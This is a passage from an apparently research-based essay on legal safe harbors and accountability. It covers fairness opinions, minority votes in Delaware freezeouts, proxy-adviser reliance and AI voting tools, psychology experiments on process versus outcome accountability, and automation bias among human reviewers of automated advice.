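The lower premiums look like the result of real scrutiny, but the acquirer's return around the announcement was 2.3% lower when it had an opinion, especially if it was paying a high premium. Kisgen and colleagues conclude that investors are skeptical of these deals. However, an acquirer's directors can choose whether to buy an opinion, and those who already doubt a deal may be the most likely to want one. In that case, the poor returns would be due to the deals rather than the opinions.

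Researchers who tried to deal with such problems disagree. Liu (2015) studied deals from 1996 to 2011, corrected for the fact that companies choose whether to buy fairness opinions, and found that the opinions benefited shareholders on both sides. Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, concluded that bankers and boards may be complicit in using the opinions to benefit themselves at shareholders' expense.

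There are also reasons to doubt the finding that opinions made no difference to targets. Only a fifth of targets went without an opinion, and those were probably unusual companies or deals. The data begin nine years after *Van Gorkom*, so they can't show what changed when boards started buying opinions. If a bank's doubts led a board to drop a deal before announcing it, the deal would not appear in the data.

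Shaffer tested whether banks' valuations contained real information, using discounted cash flow valuations of listed targets from 2006 to 2016. In this method, the bank forecasts the cash a company will produce and uses a discount rate to convert it into today's money. Shaffer first examined a small group of deals that unexpectedly fell through, usually because of regulators, after shareholders had received the valuations. Companies that the banks had valued more highly went on to earn better returns, even after he allowed for the premium their shareholders had lost. For completed deals, he used the acquirer's later performance to estimate what the target had been worth. The valuations helped to predict this too, beyond what the target's earlier share price could.

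He then tested whether banks skewed their valuations towards the agreed price. A company's true value is unknown, but finance theory and industry practice give a reasonable estimate of the right discount rate, so he measured how far each bank's rate departed from that estimate. Even a small departure can change the valuation noticeably. For example, a company that will produce $60 million next year and 3% more each year after that is worth 60 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03), or $1,000 million, at a discount rate of 9%. Few directors would question a rate of 9.1% instead, but it lowers the valuation by 1.6%, to about $984 million.

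In Shaffer's data, when the negotiated premium was five percentage points lower, banks raised the discount rate by about 0.1 points on average. This reduced a typical valuation by the equivalent of about 1.5 points of premium, or about 30% of the reduction needed to fully rationalize the lower price. Shaffer's published version, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?*, still finds this catering to the negotiated price after separating it from legitimate disagreements about value.

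Cain's *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, by contrast, found that in deals from 1998 to 2005, banks working for targets valued them correctly on average, while banks working for acquirers valued the targets well above the offer price. This makes the acquirers' opinions a less likely cause of the lower premiums that Kisgen and colleagues found, because a valuation far above the offer gives directors no reason to pay less. Perhaps cautious boards instead both bargain harder and buy more opinions.

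The contingent fee may not be the main problem. Cain found that acquirers' banks were just as optimistic whether or not their fee depended on closing the deal. Calomiris and Hitscherich found that targets did not get higher premiums when more of their bank's fee was fixed. They also found no evidence that acquirers had corrupted banks with which they had done business before.

A fairness opinion therefore gives a target's directors some real information, yet Kisgen and colleagues found no sign that it changed the deal. Both findings could be right if directors mostly read the conclusion. A bank that thinks a price is unfair rarely issues an opinion saying that, so the word "fair" appears on good and bad deals alike and barely helps directors tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The information is in the valuation, and directors have to question the valuation to use it.

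Shaffer also found that the bias shrank in later years, especially among investment banks. He thinks this was probably a response to *Southern Peru*, in which the Court of Chancery criticized Goldman Sachs's analysis. If he is right, *Van Gorkom* led boards to buy valuations, and a judge's detailed review of one later made them less biased.

### Minority votes in buyouts by controlling shareholders

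In a freezeout, a controlling shareholder buys out all the other shareholders. If a controller owns 60% of a company worth $1 billion and buys the remaining 40% for $360 million instead of $400 million, the controller gains $40 million at the other shareholders' expense. The board is supposed to bargain for those shareholders, but the controller usually has great influence over it.

Two procedures can protect minority shareholders in a merger with a controlling shareholder. A committee of independent directors can negotiate the deal, and the controlling shareholder can make it conditional on approval by holders of a majority of the minority's shares. Before 2013, even using both only shifted the burden of proof, and a Delaware court still reviewed the merger for entire fairness.

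In *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013), the Court of Chancery offered controllers a larger reward: it would apply the business judgment rule if they committed in advance to both protections. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Majority-of-the-Minority Voting and Fairness in Freezeout Mergers* (2014), the stated rationale was that the two protections together protect shareholders as well as a merger with an unrelated buyer would. The Delaware Supreme Court endorsed the rule in 2014.

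Controllers responded by holding more minority votes. Restrepo (2021), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that the share of freezeouts with such a vote rose from below 40% to more than 80%. Independent committees were already normal and stayed so. But the minority did not do noticeably better, with no significant change in the premium, the target's share returns, or how much the controller raised its first offer. Deals were also about as likely to be completed as before, so the votes had not blocked as many deals as some lawyers feared.

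*MFW* added a shareholder vote and removed the court's review of the price at the same time. If shareholders' gains stayed the same, the vote was worth about as much to them as the review it replaced. Restrepo suggests that strict review gave minority shareholders substantial protection before 2013, and that the new procedure protected them about equally well afterwards.

On a less favorable reading, the votes did very little, and gains held steady for some other reason, such as the existing committees. Rock (2018), in *MOM Approval in a World of Active Shareholders*, surveyed American freezeouts from 2010 to 2017 and looked closely at three deals in which large, active investors objected. He found no case in which shareholders got a higher price from the controller by threatening to block a deal. By contrast, European rules that require a buyer to reach 90–95% ownership do attract investors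 who hold out for more money. The only successful veto he found was in 2007, when shareholders stopped the Dolan family from taking Cablevision private, and neither side was happy with the result. Rock therefore questions whether a committee and a vote justify courts giving up their own review.

Entire fairness review seems to have raised what minority shareholders received in freezeouts, judging by an earlier change in Delaware law. In *Siliconix* (2001), the Court of Chancery exempted freezeouts from this review if the controller made a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from their holders. Mergers that achieved the same thing still faced strict review. Subramanian (2007), in *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs*, found that minority shareholders earned significantly less in tender offers than in mergers. A follow-up study by Restrepo found that the gap appeared only after *Siliconix*,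 and that controllers had begun to use tender offers more often.

This supports Restrepo's premise, but it is also a problem for the idea that procedure can replace review. Restrepo and Subramanian (2015), in *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes*, explain that from 2002 a tender offer could escape strict review only if it depended on acceptance by a majority of the minority shareholders. The target's board also usually appointed an independent committee. On paper, these deals had much the same protections that *MFW* later rewarded, but the minority shareholders still received less.

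The protections differed. In a tender offer, the controller goes directly to the shareholders, and the committee can only advise them whether to accept. Under *MFW*, the committee must be able to refuse the deal. Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, also worried that tender offers put subtle pressure on shareholders to sell. If these differences explain the gap, much of the protection comes from the committee's power and willingness to refuse. A record of its meetings is poor evidence of that willingness, as *Southern Peru* showed.

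The 2015 study also found that controllers and their lawyers react to very weak signals. In *Cox Communications* (2005), Strine suggested, in a comment that did not bind other judges, treating all freezeouts alike and giving deference to those with both protections. Afterwards, tender offers became less common, minority votes became more common, and the difference in shareholders' gains between tender offers and mergers disappeared. About half of freezeout mergers still had no minority vote at that stage, so more controllers evidently responded to a firm rule than to the comment.

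These samples are small. Restrepo and Subramanian had 79 deals between *Siliconix* and *Cox* and 66 between *Cox* and *MFW*. Freezeouts are rare, and controllers choose which protections to offer, so Restrepo calls his *MFW* results preliminary. With so few deals, a study could find "no significant change" even if shareholders had gained or lost a moderate amount.

The evidence on how controllers respond is much stronger, because it now also covers a weakening of the reward. Restrepo and Subramanian studied the effect of three decisions from 2022 and 2023 that unintentionally discouraged minority votes (*Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, 2026). The share of freezeouts with a vote fell from about 80% to about 45%, which they consider a step in the wrong direction. Controllers may also fear that activist investors will use the vote to extract a higher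 price, so Restrepo and Subramanian propose requiring approval from a majority of the original minority instead.

Delaware's legislature has since strengthened the reward for following procedure. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, added safe harbors for deals with controlling shareholders to section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. A freezeout still needs both an independent committee and a minority vote to qualify, but most other deals with a controller need only one of them. Shareholders can still argue that the committee lacked important facts, acted in bad faith or was grossly negligent. Southern Peru's purchase of Minera was not a freezeout, so a committee's approval alone could protect a similar deal today, and shareholders would have to discredit the committee before a judge considered whether the price was fair.

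A shareholder challenged SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the plaintiff argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally removed the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies. The Supreme Court answered that the Court of Chancery can still hear these claims, and that the legislature may set out steps that, if followed, rule out damages and other relief. It pointed out that charter clauses protecting careless directors from damages already work similarly. The Supreme Court also accepted that SB 21 could apply to past deals that nobody had challenged in court when the bill was introduced.

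Restrepo and Subramanian expect votes by minority shareholders to become more common again under SB 21, but Restrepo's earlier results give little reason to expect prices to rise too.

### Fund managers and outside voting advice

Fund managers vote their clients' shares at thousands of company meetings a year. Most use a proxy adviser, a firm that researches the proposals and recommends how to vote. The two main ones, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, can also fill in and submit a manager's ballots automatically. This puts the manager in much the same position as a radiologist with an "approve" button.

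In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required fund managers to adopt written policies for voting in their clients' interests. According to Harvey Pitt, who chaired the SEC at the time, the hope was that managers would state a policy and others could later see how well they had followed it (Hamilton, 2013).

The rule also had to deal with conflicts of interest. For example, a manager whose sister company does investment banking for a business may be tempted to vote with that business's executives. In the SEC's *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004), a letter to a small proxy adviser, staff wrote that following an independent firm's recommendations could "cleanse the vote" of the manager's conflict, provided the manager first checked that the firm was competent and impartial. Four months later, in the SEC's *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004), staff agreed that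 managers could review a proxy adviser's general procedures for handling conflicts instead of investigating its ties to each company.

Neither letter excused managers from thinking about their votes. Staff warned that managers who relied on a conflicted proxy adviser could breach their duty of care, and told them to keep checking for new conflicts. But Pitt thought the letters encouraged managers who feared conflicts to adopt a policy of voting as an outside firm advised. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a January 2026 speech, the director of the SEC's investment management division, speaking for himself, conceded that the agency's actions may have led managers to see proxy advice as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor". He also acknowledged that outsourcing had spread from conflicted votes to ordinary ones.

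SEC staff withdrew both letters on September 13, 2018 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC No-Action Letters on Investment Adviser Responsibilities in Voting Client Proxies*, 2018). Two months later, Doyle (2018) published figures on "robo-voting", or automatically voting as a proxy adviser recommends. He counted 175 asset managers, with more than $5 trillion in total, that had historically voted with ISS more than 95% of the time.

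That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many votes are routine, such as re-electing an unopposed director. If 90% of a manager's votes are routine, the manager could reject a third of ISS's advice on the rest and still agree with it about 97% of the time. The subject is also politically charged, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* notes that a corporate-funded think tank produced one of the critical reports.

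Other evidence suggests that fewer managers follow blindly. *Another Link in the Chain* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) looked at environmental and social resolutions and found little sign of systematic overreliance on proxy advisers. The largest managers supported these resolutions less often than ISS did. *Only one in five investors vote based on proxy advisers' policies* (IR Magazine) reports a survey of 1,086 investors in which 20.6% said they used a proxy adviser's voting policy and 70.9% said they used their own. However, investors have an obvious reason to say they use their own.

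The best evidence comes from Glass Lewis's records, which show whether a fund submitted each ballot by hand or let the system submit it. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, found that about 80% of the funds had given Glass Lewis custom rules to apply. The resulting recommendations differed from the standard ones on more than 20% of ballots. On some environmental, social and governance votes, the funds with custom rules departed from the standard advice up to half the time, even when the system submitted their ballots.

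A fund can therefore disagree with its proxy adviser's standard advice on many ballots without anyone at the fund looking at them. The disagreement may reflect a policy that the fund chose once, before the voting season, and has followed automatically since, though earlier researchers often treated it as a sign of independent research.

Hu and colleagues use manual submission as their measure of attention. This measure is imperfect because a person can submit a ballot by hand without reading anything. But funds without custom rules departed from the standard advice more often on the ballots they submitted by hand, even in comparisons of the same fund's votes at the same company in different years, which gives some grounds for trusting the measure.

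On this measure, funds were much more likely to vote by hand on major or disputed matters, such as a fight for control of the board, than on other matters, and this difference was larger among funds with custom rules. Hu and colleagues think custom rules free those funds to concentrate on the votes where research is most useful. This is the most encouraging evidence about delegation in any of the three settings, because some managers seem to automate routine votes and spend the saved time on difficult ones. It doesn't show whether they voted better as a result.

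Some asset managers are now replacing proxy advisers with AI. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped proxy advisers for an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ. A company memo quoted in the trade publication Banking Dive describes the business as the first major investment firm to completely stop relying on proxy advisers for American votes. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, says the business will rely solely on the platform. But according to the memo, as quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, the AI analyzes more than 3,000 company meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Those managers oversee AI, and they face the same temptation to accept a ready-made answer as they did when it came from ISS.

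The SEC director also recommended AI in his January speech. He imagined an agent that would read hundreds of company filings and recommend votes "pretty much, for free", and said that people would need to review its output. Review would then be the main cost a manager could still cut. *The Fiduciary Test for AI in Proxy Voting* (Beigi and Brutian, 2026), written on behalf of Glass Lewis, argues that the question for investors is now what standard should govern AI, not whether to use it. Glass Lewis sells AI tools, so it has an interest in how regulators respond.

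The SEC has not offered managers a new safe harbor for following advice. Its December 2026 *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* repeats that managers who vote should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports the chairman's view that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser.

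The guidance also lets managers avoid votes they don't intend to think about. A manager and a client can agree that the manager will always abstain, or will not vote at all. They can also choose mirror voting, which Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, describes as casting a fund's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. According to the January speech, many managers who trade by formula keep voting, often on a proxy adviser's default settings, because it seems "safer" than not voting. Openly abstaining involves no more judgment than voting on default settings, but it leaves an accurate record.

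### How behavior responds to a procedural reward

Fairness opinions peaked at around 80% of targets, and minority votes at around 80% of freezeouts. When the reward weakened, minority votes fell by almost half within a few years, but most target boards were still buying fairness opinions in the 1990s, years after the 1986 charter clauses had removed most of the threat of damages for carelessness. Reliance on proxy advisers was still common enough to worry the SEC's director more than seven years after staff had withdrawn the letters.

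The difference probably depends on who bears the burden of the procedure. A controller who grants a minority vote risks losing the deal, whereas directors buy a fairness opinion with the company's money, and a fund manager who follows a proxy adviser avoids the work of forming a view. People drop a burdensome step when the law stops rewarding it, but keep one that makes their work easier. Withdrawing a safe harbor may therefore end the careful behavior it encouraged while the careless behavior continues.

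Widespread adoption of a procedure is also little evidence of its quality. Minority votes spread to most freezeouts without a noticeable improvement in price, and fairness opinions became standard while the valuations behind them still leaned towards the agreed price. The clearest signs that decisions themselves changed came when judges could examine their substance. Banks skewed their valuations less after *Southern Peru*, and minority shareholders received less when *Siliconix* let controllers avoid a review of the price. Both findings compare outcomes before and after a court ruling, so other changes at the same time may explain them.

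These studies can't establish that the procedures were only paperwork. None of them measured a catch rate, because nobody knows which deals or votes were mistakes. Researchers have to use substitutes such as the average premium, which can miss rare but valuable catches. Suppose that one freezeout in fifty is priced 30% too low and that a minority vote forces the controller to pay full value. The average price across all fifty deals would rise by less than 1%, too little to detect in samples of this size, though that company's shareholders would be far better off.

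## Do people think better when they answer for their reasoning or for their results?

Psychologists can set tasks that have a right answer and see who makes mistakes, which researchers who study mergers and shareholder votes cannot do. They tell some participants to expect questions about how they reached their judgments (process accountability) and others that only the accuracy of their judgments will count (outcome accountability). Under hybrid accountability, participants answer for both.

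In most early experiments, people thought better when they answered for their reasoning. In later experiments, this advantage depended on the task. When 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting world events, those who answered for their results did better.

### The case for answering for one's reasoning

One influential early experiment concerned sunk costs. Suppose a company has spent $5 million on a failing product. It should spend another $1 million only if it expects to get more than $1 million back, but the managers who chose the product may spend it anyway, because stopping means admitting that the $5 million is gone. According to Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation on accountability, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people who expected to explain how they decided put less extra money into a failing course of action than people who expected to answer for the results.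 Perhaps people judged by results need the project to recover, whereas people who only have to give reasons can say that the facts have changed.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce this result in two experiments, the second with a stronger accountability instruction than the original, and found no effect in either. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt and records it as failed. The underlying tendency to keep investing in failing projects has replicated somewhat better. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's 1976 study, in which people invested more in a failing project if they had chosen it themselves.

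In a study of probability judgments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants who had to justify their procedure were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. They also used more of the available information, which helped only if the information was relevant. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that these participants used irrelevant information more often too. Outcome accountability only made people's judgments noisier. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without telling him how to do it.

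It is still unclear why process accountability helps when it does. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that answering for results causes stress, but Sluga knows of only one study that measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Patil and colleagues suspect that the experiments treated the two groups differently. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views, while those under outcome accountability often just got a bonus for being right.

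### Simple tasks, complex tasks and bad rules

The advantage of process accountability depends on how the clues in a task combine. In an elemental task, each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer, as when every extra bedroom raises the price of a house by the same sum. In a configural task, the clues interact, as when two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks but not in configural ones.

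Their explanation is that people solve elemental tasks by working out how much each clue is worth, and they do this more carefully if they have to explain themselves. In configural tasks it works better to remember similar cases, and having to explain a judgment doesn't improve anyone's memory. (Patil and colleagues' review goes further and credits outcome accountability with better performance on configural tasks, but de Langhe and colleagues report only that the advantage of process accountability disappeared.)

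Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to explain would harm performance on configural tasks, because it would push people to look for rules where memory works better. They asked 144 people in Berlin to estimate how toxic imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Participants practiced on 25 bugs, judging each ten times, and saw the right answer after every estimate. On 20 of the 250 trials, chosen at random, participants in one group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

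The explanations made no clear difference. On new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points in the group that had to explain their estimates and 5.5 in the control group. The data were more than five times as likely if the groups did not really differ as if they did. About half of the people who gave explanations relied on rules, compared with 44% of the control group. A second experiment, with 110 people and an elemental task, should have shown the benefit that de Langhe and colleagues had found, but the errors were 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without.

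Everyone in these experiments, including the control group, earned money for accurate estimates, so they were all already answering for their results. The experiments show that also having to explain their reasoning added little, not that explaining is useless. Participants became less confident on the trials where they had to explain themselves, but only after giving their estimates, so they could not use the doubt to improve them.

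Accountability can also affect whether people follow a recommended method. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied two opposite mistakes, sticking to a standard practice that doesn't suit the task and abandoning one that does. Process accountability encourages the first mistake and outcome accountability the second. According to Sluga's summary, people who answered for their results did better when the standard practice didn't suit the task.

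Patil and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less willing to use a rule the researchers gave them and tried to beat it. Whether this is wise depends on the rule. Suppose a rule for answering yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time and nobody can tell when it will fail. Departing from it in a random fifth of cases lowers accuracy from 80% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if conditions change and the rule becomes no better than a coin toss, someone who always follows it will be right only half the time, while someone who sometimes departs from it has a chance of finding something better.

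### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most accountability experiments last less than a day, which gives people little time to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes one that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a forecasting competition funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 participants were mostly American, male and highly educated. They gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update them until each question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

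Everyone first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

Forecasters under outcome accountability answered only for their accuracy, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The forecasters received a score whenever a question they had forecast closed, about three times a month.

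Forecasters under process accountability received a monthly score out of 100, and the researchers promised that bad luck would not lower it. Half of the score came from activity a computer could count: forecast updates, links cited, news stories opened and analytical comments written. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years of the competition. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the course, without seeing the probabilities.

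Forecasters under hybrid accountability received both scores, weighted equally. The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast. Someone who assigned the probability in the third column to the right answer on every yes-or-no question would get the same Brier score.

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Share of comment readings that changed the reader's forecast |
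| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |

Outcome and process accountability differed by 0.23 standard deviations, which is small, and hybrid and process accountability differed by 0.15. The difference was less certain among individual forecasters. Those under process accountability had slightly worse Brier scores than those under outcome accountability, but the researchers found no reliable difference when they used the plain distance between forecast and result instead of its square.

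Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group was ahead on later ones. Chang and colleagues had thought that process accountability might do better at first, because standard practice protects beginners from common errors. The gap between the groups' average forecasts also widened between the opening and closing of each question. Forecasters' scores on that question can't explain the widening, because they arrived only after it closed. The outcome group may have paid closer attention to the news, or been more willing to change their minds when it mattered.

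A separate comparison suggests that people forecast much better when they answer for results than when they answer for nothing. Forecasters without accountability had a Brier score of 0.41 (lower is better), against 0.28 for those with outcome accountability, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. However, the unaccountable forecasters entered the competition by a different route and took no course. The course probably doesn't explain the gap, because forecasters who answered for results without taking it did just as well (0.27), but other differences between the groups might.

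In every condition, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate of the three. Perhaps careful forecasters naturally cite sources and update their forecasts often, and rewarding other people for doing the same doesn't make them careful.

Another possible explanation is that the outcome group had better information. Forecasters under process accountability learned how each question turned out, but they did not receive a full breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The hybrid group received accuracy scores throughout, and its members were about as accurate individually as those in the outcome group. People who saw their accuracy scores but answered only for their reasoning might therefore do just as well, but the tournament did not include such a group.

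Chang and colleagues also admit that they had only one chance to design each condition, and that critics could call their version of process accountability unfairly weak. About 80% of participants stayed to the end under process accountability, compared with 85% under outcome accountability.

Process accountability helped people share what they knew. When outside forecasters read comments from the process group, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the comment. The process group's comments were therefore more persuasive but no more accurate as guides. Anyone who judges a person's thinking by their written explanation could likewise rate a persuasive explanation above an equally sound but less persuasive one.

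### What decides which works better

People can learn from outcomes only if they find out what happened. The forecasters saw several questions close each month, each with a clear answer. But a loan officer who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

Feedback also has to be reasonably free of noise. Suppose someone's usual method is right 60% of the time and a new one 65%. They would need to use each method about 750 times before the gap in results was twice the variation that chance typically produces. Until then, outcome accountability may lead them to drop the better method after a run of bad luck.

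Process accountability works better when somebody already knows which steps lead to good results. But Chang and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that people tend to do worse than algorithms in these predictable settings, partly because their attention lapses. A job is also easier to automate when its steps can be written down precisely.

It also matters whether people know what their audience wants to hear. Sluga describes a 1983 experiment in which Philip Tetlock asked people for their opinions on controversial issues. Those who knew their audience's opinion moved towards it, while those who didn't thought about the issues in more complex ways. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar problem in advertising agencies, where research staff answer to supervisors who like numbers and creative staff answer to people who trust personal judgment. If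 both have to justify themselves, each may favor their own department's way of deciding, which makes it harder for them to agree. An overseer whose employer obviously wants quick approvals is also in the position of knowing what the audience wants.

The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn of it. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Expecting to justify themselves reduced this bias, but only if they knew before they started reading. People who find out after committing themselves tend to look for arguments that support what they have already done. An overseer who is asked for reasons only after clicking "approve" may do the same.

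Accountability doesn't work if people don't notice it. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes three Dutch experiments in which participants estimated how likely it was that the head of a bankrupt semi-public organization was guilty of mismanagement. They read 18 pieces of evidence, half pointing towards mismanagement and half away from it. In the first two experiments, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators, the written material told some participants that others would assess their judgments. This notice had no effect, and some of them missed or ignored it.

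In the third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, some participants expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. They remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it. But they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in their written reasons, and the case had no right answer, so the experiment shows that they paid closer attention, not that they reached better verdicts. The participants were also different people from those in the first two experiments, so the face-to-face meeting may not be the only reason the results differed.

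### How a request for reasons differs from a safe harbor

In a typical experiment, participants know that someone will ask for their reasons but not what will count as a good reason. Patil and colleagues think this explains much of the benefit of process accountability, because people who can't tell what the questioner wants have to prepare for any objection. Under a safe harbor, people know in advance what will satisfy the court. Once they complete the listed steps, looking for problems outside the list gives them no further protection. Patil and colleagues warn that clear standards can lead people to conform even to defective practices.

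The business judgment rule is somewhere in between. Directors can't be sure what a judge will consider grossly negligent, which gives them some reason to criticize their own thinking. But their lawyers learn from each ruling what judges look for. After *Van Gorkom*, for example, boards started buying fairness opinions.

Participants in an experiment also expect someone to read or hear their reasons soon, whereas an overseer usually has to defend a decision only if it causes harm and someone complains. If one approval in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit, a court reads only one of the 10,000 justifications the overseer wrote. Reusing standard wording then saves a lot of work at little risk, especially if the safe harbor requires only that a justification exists.

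Of the conditions in these experiments, the tournament's process condition comes closest to a safe harbor, because it taught people good practice and rewarded them for following it even when their forecasts were wrong. It was also harder to game than most safe harbors would be, because forecasters did not know exactly which activities the computer counted, and half of their score depended on whether independent readers found their reasoning useful. Forecasters in this condition were still less accurate than people who answered for their results. The hybrid group also had to give reasons but lost little accuracy, perhaps because good reasons did not excuse wrong forecasts.

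## Do human reviewers catch the errors in AI recommendations?

In most accountability experiments, people had to find an answer themselves, whereas an overseer is given an answer and has to notice when it is wrong. When researchers plant errors in automated advice, reviewers typically catch some and miss many. Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which recommendations were wrong. They instead report how long reviews took or how often reviewers disagreed with the system, and neither measures the share of errors that reviewers caught.

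### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Dr. Holt made an omission error by approving a head scan in three seconds after the tool had missed a bleed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist recommended that pilots in a simulator shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

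Psychologists explain automation bias in two ways. People may save effort by accepting the machine's answer instead of searching for evidence, or they may trust the machine more than its performance justifies. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which a person never looks at the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. A log of which files a reviewer opened can reveal only the weak form.

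In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how much people's checking improved on an imperfect aid. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed 3.9 of these instructions on average.

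Students with the aid still did better, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. But someone who followed the aid every time would have handled 88 correctly. The students caught 5.6 of the aid's 12 mistakes (47%), but they also went wrong on 5 of the 88 events it had right, which cancelled out nearly all the benefit of their checking.

These students also had to keep a moving target centered with a joystick, so divided attention may explain some of their errors. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical images.

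### Which kinds of accountability reduced errors

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar flying task and varied what students were held accountable for. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as how fast they responded or how well they tracked the target, did not reduce these errors. An employer who holds reviewers accountable for speed therefore shouldn't expect this to make them catch more errors.

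A smaller experiment also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, unless they had been told they were accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots already know that their mistakes can kill people, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. The pilots who *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. However, careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel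 accountable.

Warning people about possible system errors seems to do more to make them check AI recommendations than telling them they are responsible for the decision. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, while those who had read that the decision was their responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. The experiment did not measure what share of the AI's errors participants caught.

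Skitka found a similar pattern in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, these groups caught 36%, 45% and 57% of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did working in pairs. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

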